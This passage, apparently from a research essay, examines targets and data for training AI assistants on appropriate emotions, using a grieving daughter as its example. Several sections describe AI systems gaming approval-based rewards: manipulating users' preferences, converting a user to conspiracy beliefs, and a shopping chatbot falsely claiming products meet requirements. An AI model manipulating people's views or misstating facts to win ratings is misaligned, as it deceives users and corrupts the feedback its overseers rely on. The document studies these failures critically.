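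The source of these wants also matters. *Desired emotions across cultures*, a study by Tamir, Schwartz and others, found that people want emotions that suit their values. People who valued openness to change wanted more interest and excitement, and people who valued tradition and similar things wanted more calm and less fear, regardless of what they actually felt. Wants therefore seem to express who a person is, but they may also reflect culture, since people take many of their values from the culture around them. *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* argues that treating happiness as the ultimate aim may be more typical of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies than of others. It contrasts them with Confucian cultures, which value a balance between pleasures and pains.

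A cultural origin doesn't by itself discredit a want, since people's standards for which emotions fit a situation have cultural origins too. The worry is stronger when someone reports a social rule as their own wish. *Perceiving societal pressure to be happy is linked to poor well-being*, a study of many countries, found that in most of them people who felt more pressure to be happy and not sad had fewer positive emotions, lower life satisfaction and more symptoms of depression and anxiety. In many countries, though, the pressure was unrelated to the positive measures, and in a few it was associated with higher life satisfaction. The study measured perceived pressure, not wants, so it doesn't show that people who have adopted happiness as an ideal would be better off without it.

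Advertising is a plausible influence, but the evidence is thinner. Psychology in Action's *Is Happiness Feeling What's "Right"?* observes that many marketing campaigns draw on the pursuit of happiness, linking happiness to products such as soft drinks and clothes. Tsai and colleagues cite studies that connect people's ideal affect with their choice of consumer products, and note that excited expressions are common in American children's storybooks and on leaders' websites. Advertisers therefore have a reason to appeal to the feelings people want, but these studies don't establish whether advertising changes which feelings people want.

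Finally, what people say they want doesn't always match what they choose. In the meta-analysis, European Americans reported valuing calm more than excitement. Tsai and colleagues describe experiments in which participants played games that involved trusting other people with money. East Asians gave more to people with calm expressions than to those with excited or neutral ones, but European Americans gave as much to the excited as to the calm. They may have stated an aspiration that didn't affect their choices, or chosen out of a habit they would disown. A developer who relies on what people say will sometimes serve an ideal they don't live by, and one who relies on what they choose will face the problem of the cheated man and his 25 evenings.

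### What the mourner wants

The woman whose mother died two weeks ago wants her sadness to fall from 9 to 5, 2 points below the fitting level. Many people would accept 5 as the assistant's target because the grief is hers and she asked for help with it.

Her single number may be an average over situations in which she wants different levels of sadness. Suppose she is a teacher who wants a sadness of 2 in the classroom and 8 on Sunday evenings, when she and her sister sort through their mother's things. If she has only those two occasions in mind, the average is 5. An assistant that kept her at 5 throughout would leave her 3 points sadder than she wants to be in front of her pupils and 3 points less sad than she wants to be with her sister.

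If she arrives numb one Sunday, with a sadness of 3, an assistant that follows her wishes has a reason to make her sadder, perhaps by asking about a photograph she has mentioned. This would be alarming if the company had decided she wasn't grieving enough, but it is much less alarming when she has said she wants to grieve that evening and is free to change her mind.

She is also furious with the hospital, although its staff did everything they could. She says she wants to feel less angry and wishes she didn't want somebody punished. Breathing exercises might reduce her anger for the night without changing her desire for punishment. Finding out what the staff did would be more likely to end that desire, but reading the notes might upset her first. If the assistant's reward depends only on how she feels at the end of the conversation, it will favour the breathing exercises.

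What she wants to feel can also conflict with other things she wants. When she asks whether her mother was in pain at the end, she wants a true answer but not the sadness it would bring. The formula includes only her wish to avoid sadness, so an evasive reply scores better on this target too.

Now suppose her relatives keep telling her to be strong, and she tells the assistant she wants to be over it, with her sadness at 1. The assistant could ask, as a friend might, whether that is her own wish or theirs, and on reflection she might say she only wants to stop worrying her family. But if she says she does want it, the assistant has no grounds under this target for further doubt, even if she would not approve of that wish a year later.

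## Emotions people endorse on reflection

A woman whose mother died two weeks ago may ask an assistant to help her get over it by the end of the month, and a year later wish she had grieved for longer. The endorsement target is designed for cases like this. It maximises P(A | e), the probability that she approves on reflection (A) of what she felt (e).

People often judge their feelings more sensibly afterwards than at the time. Someone who shouts at a parking attendant, for example, may be embarrassed about it a few hours later. People also approve of some painful feelings, so aiming for the emotions they endorse on reflection doesn't mean keeping everyone cheerful. Like the wanted-emotion target, this target needs no theory of how sad a death is. It also doesn't hold a grieving woman to what she said when her grief was worst. But to train a system on it, a developer has to decide what "after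 reflection" means.

### Who reflects, when and with whose help

Suppose the developer asks the woman whether it was good that her sadness fell from 9 to 5 in the first month. She might say yes that evening, no on the first anniversary, and yes again ten years later. Her answer might also change if she reads her mother's medical notes, learns that the assistant was trying to cheer her up, or talks it over with her sister, a priest or the assistant itself. A developer who can't wait a year will probably ask a language model to predict her answer, and the judgment will then depend on how that model represents a thoughtful person.

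She could also approve of a feeling but object to how it came about. She may be glad she felt calmer but furious to discover that the assistant had calmed her by persuading her to stop answering her sister's calls. P(A | e) depends only on the emotion, so it averages over the decent and underhand ways of producing it. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "preference-change preferences" for people's wishes about how their preferences form. It argues that these wishes matter even when people are content with the resulting preferences.

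In the survey behind *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users. Some objected to bias, and others wanted AI to "leave the decision to the human". If an assistant steered such a person's grief, they could end up with a feeling they approve of, produced by a method they had already rejected.

### Ideal conditions and the regress

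In many fields, the standard way to specify good reflection is to define a person's idealised preferences as the ones they would have after thinking rationally, with full information, enough time and no pressure. Often the person must also be calm. For the mourner, this would mean that she knows what the doctors know, her relatives have stopped telling her to be strong, and she has a quiet month to think. Each condition removes a recognisable source of error.

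Franklin and colleagues object that these conditions are themselves second-order preferences, or meta-preferences. Somebody has to prefer the calm woman's verdict to the distraught woman's. Some people may feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives, and Franklin and colleagues cite research suggesting that emotional decisions can be more consistent than unemotional ones. Requiring calm is especially awkward when the question is about emotions, because calm is itself one of the feelings being judged. The mourner might say that she understood what she had lost only during the week she couldn't get out of bed.

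The developer could let her choose the conditions, but would then have to decide what state she should be in when she chooses. She will probably choose calm if she is already calm, but may not if she is grieving. Asking her to reflect on that choice raises the same question again, so the developer eventually has to pick conditions that she hasn't approved through further reflection.

Franklin and colleagues don't dismiss idealised preferences. They want any account of a person's best interests to include that person's meta-preferences, but they add that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. Carlsmith (2021) goes further in *On the limits of idealized values*, arguing that people can't forever aim to approximate the self they would become in ideal conditions, and must actively create themselves, often in the present. If he is right, the mourner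 is partly deciding what kind of daughter to be, and there may be no settled answer for an assistant to predict.

The regress matters only when her verdict depends on the conditions under which she reflects. If she would approve of her grief whether calm or upset, and with or without the medical notes, the developer can choose any of these conditions. Her verdict on a month spent in bed probably would depend on them.

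People can also endorse incompatible outcomes on reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* defines a transformative experience as one that teaches people something they couldn't have learned without it and also changes them personally, for example in their core preferences. It gives the example of falling in love for the first time, and losing a parent may be another. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, argue that for such life-changing choices, asking whether people are better off by their own judgement gives no unique answer, because they might be happy either way. If the mourner has a 90% chance of approving of a year's grief and a 90% chance of approving of a month's, the endorsement target gives no reason to prefer either. Paul and Sunstein suggest that welfare might decide such cases, though they see serious questions about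 whether the alternatives can be compared.

### Judging events from the final preference state

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, give reflective endorsement a mathematical form. They assume that AI systems will inevitably change what people want, so they try to limit how, instead of treating preferences as fixed. Their notation describes a person and an AI system interacting over a series of steps t, from 0 to T:

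- xₜ is the state of the world, including the person's circumstances.
- θₜ is the person's preference state, which has layers: immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values.
- bₜ is what the person believes about the world.
- aₜ is what the AI system does.
- mₜ is the structure of the interaction, such as how the system frames options, which its designers control.
- τ is the trajectory, meaning the whole sequence of these states and actions.
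- T is the horizon, the time at which the person looks back, and θ_T is their preference state at that time.

D(τ; θ_T) measures how dissatisfied the person is with the trajectory, judged by their final preferences. It is high if they would prefer some readily available revision of what happened. A way of behaving is acceptable only if D stays within a tolerance ε set by the designer. The system tries to improve the person's estimated well-being, subject to this and several other limits.

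This version covers the whole course of events, so the mourner can object to what the assistant did about her sister's calls even if she liked the calm. It also sets a limit on her dissatisfaction instead of a score to maximize, so once her dissatisfaction is within the tolerance, the assistant gains nothing by winning more approval.

Kanwal and Tran do not specify how to measure dissatisfaction. A simple measure would be the rating of the best available alternative minus the rating of what happened. Suppose a year after the death, the mourner gives 4 points to an assistant that listened and helped her sleep. She would have given 6 to one that helped her write down her memories of her mother. Her dissatisfaction is 2, which is acceptable if the tolerance is 3 but not if it is 1.

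The designer still has to choose a time horizon, because the daughter may be satisfied after a month but not after ten years. The layers may also conflict, since she could want a quick recovery now but reject it because of how she sees herself as a daughter. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that such choices involve substantive moral commitments.

### When the assistant has shaped the judge

Suppose an AI assistant ends a woman's grief in a week by persuading her that mourning is self-indulgent. A year later she is cheerful and back at work, and she thanks the assistant. Her thanks are sincere because she no longer sees what was lost, but she approves of the assistant's influence partly because it changed how she thinks about mourning.

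The table gives invented ratings of four things the assistant could do. A rating of 0 means the action is no better or worse than having no assistant. The middle column uses her present view of mourning, which I assume she would keep unless the assistant changed it. The last column uses the view she would hold if the assistant had ended her grief.

| What the assistant does | Rating by her present view | Rating by her changed view |
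|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Listens and helps her sleep | 4 | 2 |
| Helps her write down her memories | 6 | −3 |
| Ends her grief in a week | −8 | 9 |

If the woman rates each course of action by the views she would hold after it, the ratings are 0, 4, 6 and 9, and ending her grief rates highest. It also passes Kanwal and Tran's test with a dissatisfaction of 0, because by her changed views no other option would have been better. By her present views, her dissatisfaction would be 6 − (−8) = 14.

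*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in general. In one example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant, trained to maximise her future satisfaction, learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits does. Alice ends up eating badly but truly satisfied. Hibbard admitted a similar error in his own plan, and a system rewarded for approval could make it too.

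Asking for her opinion throughout the year instead of only at the end doesn't solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues imagine an AI system that can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one at +100. After three exposures the total is +100, so a system that maximizes the sum of the ratings he gives at the time will convert him.

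Regret is an equally unreliable sign of manipulation. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how language models can disempower their users, counts someone's values as actually distorted only if the transcript shows that they absorbed a value from the AI and later regretted or disowned it. This standard is sensible for someone reading transcripts, who can't otherwise tell a manipulated user from a persuaded one. But it would be seriously flawed as a training signal, because a user who is thoroughly won over expresses no regret.

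But gratitude for a change of outlook doesn't show that anything went wrong. Suppose the mourner says she deserves her guilt over the early symptom she thinks she missed, and doesn't want to be talked out of it. The assistant helps her find out what the doctors know, and her guilt goes away. She might have rated this plan at −8 beforehand and 9 afterwards, the same numbers as for the assistant that ended her grief. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob, noting that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem desirable. The developer can't tell from the ratings alone which story is true.

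*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a study of people whose moral preferences shifted over time, concludes that a system should ideally follow legitimate changes and might ignore illegitimate ones, but that telling them apart requires knowing what caused each change.

### Changing the standpoint

The developer could let the mourner's present view decide. In the table, this rules out ending her grief and favours helping her write down her memories. The assistant gains nothing by changing her mind to win her approval, because it is judged by the view she held before it started.

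The drawback of using a person's initial views as the standard is that nothing she learns later can change it. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when training begins. A chatbot trained to satisfy his initial view may encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to question them on his own. It may likewise encourage guilt in the mourner who thinks she deserves to feel guilty.

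An initial view can even favour changing the person who holds it. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him into a life he comes to hate, and keep him there.

A stricter test requires approval both beforehand and afterwards. Ending her grief fails because she rejects it beforehand. Writing down her memories passes because it leaves her view unchanged and she approves both times. Derek's assistant also fails, since he regrets the result. But the test still protects her guilt, because she can refuse the conversation with the doctors based on her present view.

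Carroll and colleagues propose a still stricter rule. The system must be at least as good as no system by every view that the person could be brought to hold. Among the options that pass this test, it must choose one that no other option improves on by some view without being worse by another. In the table, only listening and doing nothing pass, and the rule selects listening because it is better by both views. Writing down her memories fails because it scores −3 by her changed view, although she would hold that view only if the assistant had ended her grief. The rule therefore lets a view that nobody wants her to have exclude an option that would help her as she is now. Carroll and colleagues accept that their rule is very cautious, and in Bob's case it permits only inaction.

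The remaining repair is to ask what she would have thought if the assistant had never influenced her. This allows for ordinary changes of mind, so a woman who would have grown less guilty by herself isn't held to the view she had in the first fortnight. But it works only if those ordinary changes are good. If her relatives would have convinced her over the year that mourning is self-indulgent, she would hold the changed view in the table even without an assistant, and by this standard the assistant should end her grief. The assistant also gets no credit for helping her reach a wiser view than she would have reached alone, unless that wiser view is already the standard.

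It is also hard to observe what the woman would have thought without the assistant's influence. A developer could withhold the assistant from some mourners and compare the groups, but this would give an average, not what she herself would have thought. "No assistant" is also unclear, since she might have talked to her sister, another chatbot or nobody. Kanwal and Tran let the comparison vary and suggest a human tutor as the standard in education. The equivalent here might be a bereavement counsellor, but choosing the counsellor raises the question of how people ought to grieve again.

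Kanwal and Tran use such a comparison as a limit alongside reflective endorsement. They cap the distance between the preferences a person is expected to have with the system and those expected under the baseline, both at each moment and in total over time. Suppose the mourner would rate the importance of mourning at 8 out of 10 without the assistant, and the assistant lowers that rating by 1 point a month. If the cap at each moment is 3 points, the assistant exceeds it in the fourth month. Kanwal and Tran describe this cap as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it limits the distance from the baseline, so even a slow change can eventually exceed it. The cap would also prevent an equally large change for the better.

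Another of their limits forbids a system from increasing factual errors in the beliefs that shape someone's preferences. This would stop the assistant from lying about the medical notes. The limit explicitly excludes moral disagreement, so it might not stop the assistant from arguing that mourning is self-indulgent.

None of these rules gets every case right. For large changes, the best rule seems to be requiring the person's approval both before and after. It rules out changes that people approve of only because the change itself made them grateful, and it doesn't let the views of a hypothetical self block a change. The rule needs an exception for someone whose present view rests on a mistake, as the guilty woman's does.

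### A dialogue that helps people reflect

Blair, Larson and Law (2025) tried to collect judgements that are more considered than a quick rating. Their system, described in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, questions people about their values and then scores an AI agent's behaviour on their behalf. They tested it with 30 participants from the University of Waterloo.

In the larger study, 21 people judged whether a computer-controlled character behaved respectfully. The character moved around a six-by-six grid with three others, picking apples and sometimes collecting rubbish, and each character owned an orchard. The procedure had several steps:

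1. The system grouped recorded episodes by similarity and showed the participant a typical one from each group.
2. The participant said whether the behaviour was respectful, and why.
3. A language model, GPT-3.5, guessed which features the participant was relying on and suggested others to consider.
4. The participant responded, and could revise their definition and go through the examples again.
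5. The system asked about the episode it was least sure of.
6. The language model used the whole conversation to classify new episodes as respectful or disrespectful.

The system measured its uncertainty as 1 minus the difference between the probabilities it gave the two labels. An episode it considered 55% likely to be respectful and 45% likely to be disrespectful had an uncertainty of 0.9, while a split of 95% to 5% gave 0.1.

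The dialogue took 16 minutes on average. Participants then labelled 50 episodes themselves, and the researchers checked the system against those labels. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of episode, was 68%. A similar system without the reflective questions achieved 59%, and guessing would give 50%. The other nine participants decided what a self-driving car should do when every choice would harm someone. For this group, accuracy was 65% with the reflective questions and 53% without, though with so few people the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

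Reflection didn't always work better than collecting labels. Small neural networks trained on 30 labels from each participant scored only 59% on respect, but 79% on the driving dilemmas, well above the dialogue system. Participants also agreed more with each other about driving than about respect. For respect, they used 12 different features between them, and only two participants used the same set.

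Interviews showed that the system's guesses and suggestions had changed how some participants defined respect. Blair and colleagues regard this as a benefit of reflection, and it may well be, since several people said they had noticed things they had previously missed. But in this small case, an AI system also helped form the standard by which it would be judged. Participants labelled their 50 episodes after the dialogue, so some of the improvement could have come from them moving towards the system's way of describing respect.

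Neither study concerned emotions. A developer could use a similar dialogue to ask the mourner which parts of her grief she values and to suggest distinctions she hadn't considered, such as between missing her mother and feeling guilty. But she would be more open to suggestion than a student judging apple-picking, so the developer would have to check whether the questions had helped her work out her own view or had given her one.

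### Feedback after the outcome

Another approach is to delay the judgement until people know how things turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) argues that someone who rates a conversation as soon as it ends is partly rating their prediction of what will follow, so a chatbot can raise the rating by making that prediction too optimistic. In the paper's method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the evaluator sees a simulated outcome before giving a rating. If the chatbot's claims about a product can't affect how the simulated purchase turns out, it has no incentive to exaggerate.

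The experiments used small language models trained for shopping advice, restaurant recommendations and online course advising, with 10,000 training comparisons for each task. A larger language model played the users, simulated the outcomes and gave the feedback. In one shopping example, the customer needed a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on offer had it. The model trained on immediate feedback said two of them did, while the one trained on hindsight feedback said none did.

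Liang and colleagues then tested two shopping models with 200 people. Each participant received a requirement, questioned a chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy, and immediately rated the service. After buyers learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

The true utility of a decision was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest suitable option was $400 scored 0.8.

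| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so a developer who looked only at those would have had no reason to prefer the model that served people much better. This is good evidence for waiting to collect ratings, at least when people are likely to mispredict a result they can check later.

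Hindsight of this kind could help with some decisions about grief. The mourner might skip the funeral to spare herself pain, and regret it when her sister describes the day. But Liang and colleagues didn't study emotions, and their mathematics assumes that the person's preferences stay the same. A shopper who needs 8K before the conversation still needs it afterwards. If the assistant has changed what the mourner thinks grief is for, an accurate simulation of the following year will show that she is grateful, and an evaluator who adopts her final view will reward the assistant for changing her mind.

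The assumption of fixed preferences suggests a different use of the method. A developer could show the mourner, or someone judging on her behalf, what would probably happen over the next year and ask her to judge it by her current standards. She would probably reject the week-long cure after seeing that she would later call mourning self-indulgent. She might also drop her guilt once she learned what the doctors know, which is the exception that her veto needed. But a language model would have to predict a year of someone's emotional life, and that prediction is much harder to check than the resolution of a television. And if losing a mother is a transformative experience, a description of the year can't tell her what living through it is like.

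## What data could teach a system which emotions are appropriate

A developer who has chosen a target still needs examples to teach it to a system. Several kinds of data look suitable, and they are easy to confuse because they all describe the same feeling. The table shows how different people, and a model, might answer questions about the sadness of the woman whose mother died two weeks ago. The figures are invented and use the same 0 to 10 scale as before.

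| Who answers | Question | Answer | What the answer measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman, now | How sad are you? | 9 | What she feels |
| The woman, now | How sad do you want to be? | 5 | What she wants to feel |
| The woman, a year later | Which levels do you approve of having felt? | 6 to 8 | What she endorses |
| Strangers | How much sadness would fit her loss? | 7 on average | What raters think fits |
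| A clinician | How much sadness can she bear and still function? | At most 4 | What is good for her |
| A prediction model | How sad do people who see a loss this way usually feel? | 8 | What is usual |

The positive-emotion target requires only the first answer. The second, third and fourth answers bear on the wanted-emotion, endorsement and fit targets, respectively. The last two match none of these four targets, but both could easily end up in a dataset labelled "appropriate emotion".

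### What each kind of data measures

Reports of current feeling are the easiest to collect, and all four targets need them. If nobody asks the woman how she feels, somebody has to infer it from what she writes. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), human readers who labelled authors' emotions agreed most about grief, sadness and fear, and least about desire, realization and relief. Readers of the woman's messages would probably agree that she is sad but might disagree about whether she is also relieved that her mother's pain is over.

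Reports of how people want to feel are almost as easy to collect, since the developer can ask a second question alongside the first. Finding out whether people later approve of their emotions takes months, and some will have stopped using the assistant by then. If dissatisfied users leave first, the remaining answers will be too favourable. There is also a separate risk that the assistant has changed what people approve of.

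Strangers can rate how well an emotion fits a situation, provided the developer asks about that specifically. If asked "Is this reaction appropriate?", they may mix accuracy with manners and morality. "How dangerous is this, and how much fear would match the danger?" is a narrower question. Strangers also know only what the developer shows them, so they can't tell, for example, whether a woman and her mother were close unless the description includes it.

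Clinicians know more about distress than most raters, but their work usually requires them to judge whether a feeling is harming someone rather than whether it fits the situation. Jiao, Murali and Afroogh (2026), in *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users*, propose that clinical psychologists rate a chatbot's replies to adolescents on two scales. The first measures whether a reply separates feelings from facts, which is close to judging whether a feeling fits. The second measures whether the reply encourages the young person to solve problems independently, which concerns what is good for them. The proposal requires close agreement among the psychologists, but the paper reports no ratings.

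Models that predict emotions draw on appraisal theory, the psychological theory that emotions arise from how a person evaluates an event. People evaluate, among other things, whether the event helps or hinders their goals, whether they can cope with it and how new it is. Someone who thinks an event threatens a goal and doubts they can cope will tend to be afraid. A model can learn such patterns from many people's evaluations and emotions, then predict what someone else will feel.

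### Usual reactions and fitting reactions

Such a model learns what people usually feel, which isn't always appropriate. Suppose 100 nurses, like the one described earlier, discover that their hospitals underpay them. Of these, 80 have given up after seeing complaints change nothing, and they report an anger of 2. The other 20 report 8, so the average is 3.2. If an anger of 8 fits the injustice, a system that treats the average as its standard will rate the 20 angriest nurses as 4.8 points too angry and try to calm them. It will rate the other 80 as slightly too calm.

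The records give an estimate of p(e | s), the probability that a person in situation s feels emotion e, but the fit target requires F(s), the emotions that s warrants. Asking a million nurses would make the estimate of 3.2 more precise without bringing it any closer to 8.

The usual reaction is still evidence of which emotion is appropriate. Most people fear bears and mourn their mothers, and they are right to. Where people know the facts and have no reason to misjudge them, their usual reaction may well be a better first guess than a developer's theory. A developer could also discard reports from people who were misinformed. That wouldn't remove the reports of the nurses who are resigned to their pay, because they know what they are paid. To discard those, the developer would have to decide beforehand that resignation is inappropriate.

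Appraisal models suggest a partial way around this problem, because they separate how a person sees an event from what the person then feels. Suppose a model predicts guilt as 10 times a person's estimate of the chance that they could have prevented the harm. The mourner thinks there was an 80% chance that she could have saved her mother by noticing a symptom, so the model predicts a guilt of 8. The doctors know the chance was zero. If the developer enters their figure instead of hers, the model predicts a guilt of 0, as the fit target requires. The model is then predicting what people feel when they see such an event correctly, rather than what she would usually feel.

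Correct evaluations don't always lead to appropriate emotions. Mason's Tony judges a mild danger accurately and still overreacts. If most people do the same, a model trained on them will predict the overreaction from accurate inputs. The dimension that concerns goals causes a different problem because it takes the person's goals as given. A man who wants his rival to fail may correctly see that the rival's illness helps him, and the model will predict that he is pleased but can't tell that pleasure is the wrong kind of emotion here.

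Cultures differ in their usual emotional reactions, and benchmarks have begun to record this. In *Tears or Cheers?*, Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026) built a test called CEDAR from scenes that draw different emotions from speakers of seven languages. White lanterns, for example, typically suggest mourning to East Asian viewers, while people from elsewhere may find them tranquil or festive. At least five native speakers of each language chose among 14 emotions for each scene, and the majority choice became the correct answer for that language.

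If white lanterns mark a funeral in one place and a party in another, sadness fits the first situation and cheerfulness fits the second, so the example doesn't show that cultures disagree about which emotion fits a situation. They would disagree if both recognised a funeral but one thought open weeping excessive. CEDAR's labels can't separate these cases because they record which emotion most speakers chose but not why. The labels also don't show how often cultures differ, since Dai and colleagues used language models to select scenes whose labels were likely to differ between languages.

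Current systems often get even the usual reaction wrong. The best of 17 models averaged 47% on the text-only scenes. Prompting a model in the user's language didn't reliably help. On Japanese data, one of Google's open models scored 30% with Japanese prompts and 44% with English ones.

### How far raters agree

If strangers are to judge whether an emotion fits a situation, it matters whether they would agree with one another. A brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 in which people rated whether someone's own emotional reaction fit their situation, either within one culture or across several. *Justification of Emotional Appeal in Computational Argumentation* (Chen and Eger, 2026) came closest, but it is about attempts to persuade people by making them feel something, such as a politician trying to frighten voters about migration.

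The study's questions are close to those a developer would ask about whether an emotion fits a situation. Raters read an argument and some factual context, then rated whether the kind of emotion suited the situation, whether its strength was in proportion to the evidence, and whether the appeal was acceptable by social and cultural norms. They also rated how well the context logically supported the argument and how justified the appeal was overall. The 1,176 pairs of arguments and contexts came from British parliamentary debates and Wikipedia, and language models had rewritten many of them. Five people rated each pair, and all the raters were native English speakers with degrees, living in the UK or the US.

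Agreement between raters was low. The correlation between two raters' rankings ranged from 0.285 to 0.390, depending on the scale. Cohen's kappa for which emotion an argument appealed to was 0.275, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These figures cover only the three raters in each group of five who agreed most with the others about overall justification, so agreement among all five was probably lower. Chen and Eger note that the figures are similar to those in earlier work on emotion.

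Other tasks give comparable results. For *ReactionBench* (2026), raters judged how strongly people reacted while watching videos, compared with the same viewer's behaviour at other moments. They only had to judge how strong a reaction was, not how strong it should have been. Two raters chose the same score 57.1% of the time, but they would have matched 44.6% of the time if each had drawn scores at random from the overall distribution. The agreement beyond chance is therefore (0.571 − 0.446) / (1 − 0.446), or about 0.23.

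For *AttuneBench* (2026), three raters tagged the emotions in conversations, and on average two raters shared only 22.5% of the tags that either had used. Appraisals may be somewhat easier to agree on. In *Appraisal Dimensions Generalise Better than Emotion Labels for Cross-Age Affect Recognition* (2026), the correlation between raters within a recorded sequence was 0.566 for whether events helped a person's goals, 0.506 for coping and 0.378 for novelty. The studies use different statistics and materials, so the differences between their figures mean little.

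There is less evidence about which emotions people in different cultures consider appropriate. *GlobalMood* (2025) collected nearly a million ratings of the mood of 1,180 songs in five languages. People agreed considerably more within countries than between them on "happy", a word that many psychologists treat as naming a universal emotion. However, these ratings describe how music sounds to people, not which feelings suit an event. Chen and Eger warn that their ratings of acceptability may not apply in other cultures.

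Low agreement between raters can be managed when it comes from carelessness or chance, because averaging removes much of the noise. A standard formula estimates the reliability of an average of k raters as kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the correlation between any two of them. With r at 0.35, three raters give a reliability of about 0.62 and 20 give about 0.92, so a developer who can pay for enough raters can get a very stable average. But if half the raters come from a tradition in which a sadness of 8 fits a mother's death and half from one in which 3 does, the average will be 5.5, which both groups reject.

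A stable average can also measure the wrong thing. Chen and Eger tested how well each separate rating predicted the overall verdict, controlling for the others. Social acceptability had the largest coefficient (0.40), followed by proportion to the evidence (0.30), the right kind of emotion (0.17) and logical support (0.10). For appeals to anger, acceptability mattered even more (0.60) and proportion much less (0.14). For appeals to guilt, the coefficient was 0.50 for proportion and close to zero for acceptability.

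The result for anger should worry a developer who wants to measure fit. Judging anger by whether it is socially acceptable comes close to the moralistic fallacy that D'Arms and Jacobson described, and it would make a nurse's anger seem inappropriate if colleagues thought it rude to complain. The evidence is indirect because it concerns trying to make an audience angry, a public act to which manners clearly apply, rather than simply being angry. A developer could drop the overall verdict and keep only the ratings of kind and proportion, but this would have limited benefit because the raters barely distinguished between the questions. A single underlying factor accounted for about 72% of the variation in their ratings.

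The same study asked two language models, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, to predict the human ratings. Their predictions had average correlations of 0.31 and 0.35 with those ratings. Stronger models are now available and may do better, but even a model that predicted the ratings perfectly would reproduce the raters' concern with acceptability.

### CARE: a new rubric at every turn

A developer can ask people which reply is better, rather than which emotion fits, and let a model work out the reasons. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, CARE (Context-Adaptive Rubric Evolution). It starts from the observation that people's needs change during a conversation. Someone may first need reassurance, then help understanding what happened, and only later advice. A fixed rubric will therefore sometimes reward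 the wrong kind of support.

CARE therefore writes a new rubric before each reply, dividing the weight among three dimensions. Cognitive empathy means understanding how the user sees the situation and helping to clarify or reframe it. Affective empathy means recognising the user's feelings and making them feel accepted. Proactive empathy means strengthening the user's ability to act. Each dimension has a few criteria written for that moment in the conversation. A judge model scores each criterion from 0 to 5.

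The model that writes the rubrics, a version of Qwen3-8B, learned to do so in two stages. It first imitated about 1,500 example rubrics. A larger language model wrote each example to suit a particular moment in a real support conversation, using the conversation, the supporter's reply and labels for the strategies in that reply. Two other models then checked it. The standard was therefore initially based on what supporters had actually done, and in one published example the supporter is a chatbot.

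The second stage used human preferences. At points in conversations between people and chatbots, three leading models each wrote a reply. Annotators saw the replies in pairs without knowing which model had written which, three annotators judged each pair, and the majority decided. This produced about 2,800 pairs of a preferred and a rejected reply. The rubric writer then earned a reward for rubrics on which the preferred reply scored higher:

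r_pref = Σ_d w_d × (1/n_d) × Σ_i tanh((s⁺_d,i − s⁻_d,i) / τ)

Here w_d is the weight of dimension d, and n_d is its number of criteria. On criterion i, the judge scores the preferred reply s⁺ and the rejected reply s⁻. The tanh function squeezes each difference into the range from −1 to 1, and τ, set at 0.7, controls how quickly it approaches those limits. On the 0-to-5 scale, a lead of 1 point contributes 0.89 and a lead of 3 points almost exactly 1. A rubric therefore gains much more from small leads on several criteria than from a large lead on one.

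There are also two smaller rewards, one for correct formatting and another for giving the most weight to the dimension that the preferred reply used most and for not ranking an unused dimension above a used one.

Once trained, the rubric writer stays fixed and supplies the reward for a chatbot. The chatbot writes six replies to the same message, and the judge model scores each against the same rubric. The reward for a reply is

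r_policy = Σ_d w_d × (1/n_d) × Σ_i s_d,i

which is the average score within each dimension, weighted by that dimension's importance at the time.

In one of the published cases, a user is frustrated by a leaking pipe and a brother who doesn't respond. The rubric weights proactive empathy at 0.45, cognitive at 0.30 and affective at 0.25. The reply offers a practical plan but little warmth, and it averages 3.5 for proactive empathy, 3.5 for cognitive and 2.5 for affective. Its total is 0.45 × 3.5 + 0.30 × 3.5 + 0.25 × 2.5 = 3.25 out of 5. If the proactive and affective weights were swapped, as they might be for someone in tears, the same reply would score 3.05.

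Huang and colleagues replaced the original rewards in two existing training methods, RLVER and the newer MICA, with this one. All versions trained the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the resulting scores on three tests of emotional support, judged by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The RLVER figure differs from the 79.2 reported earlier because the earlier test used a different judge.

| Test | RLVER | MICA | RLVER with CARE | MICA with CARE |
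|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentientBench | 46.5 | 79.0 | 91.4 | 87.4 |
| EQBench3 | 44.2 | 51.5 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| EMPA | 26.1 | 52.1 | 95.8 | 94.8 |

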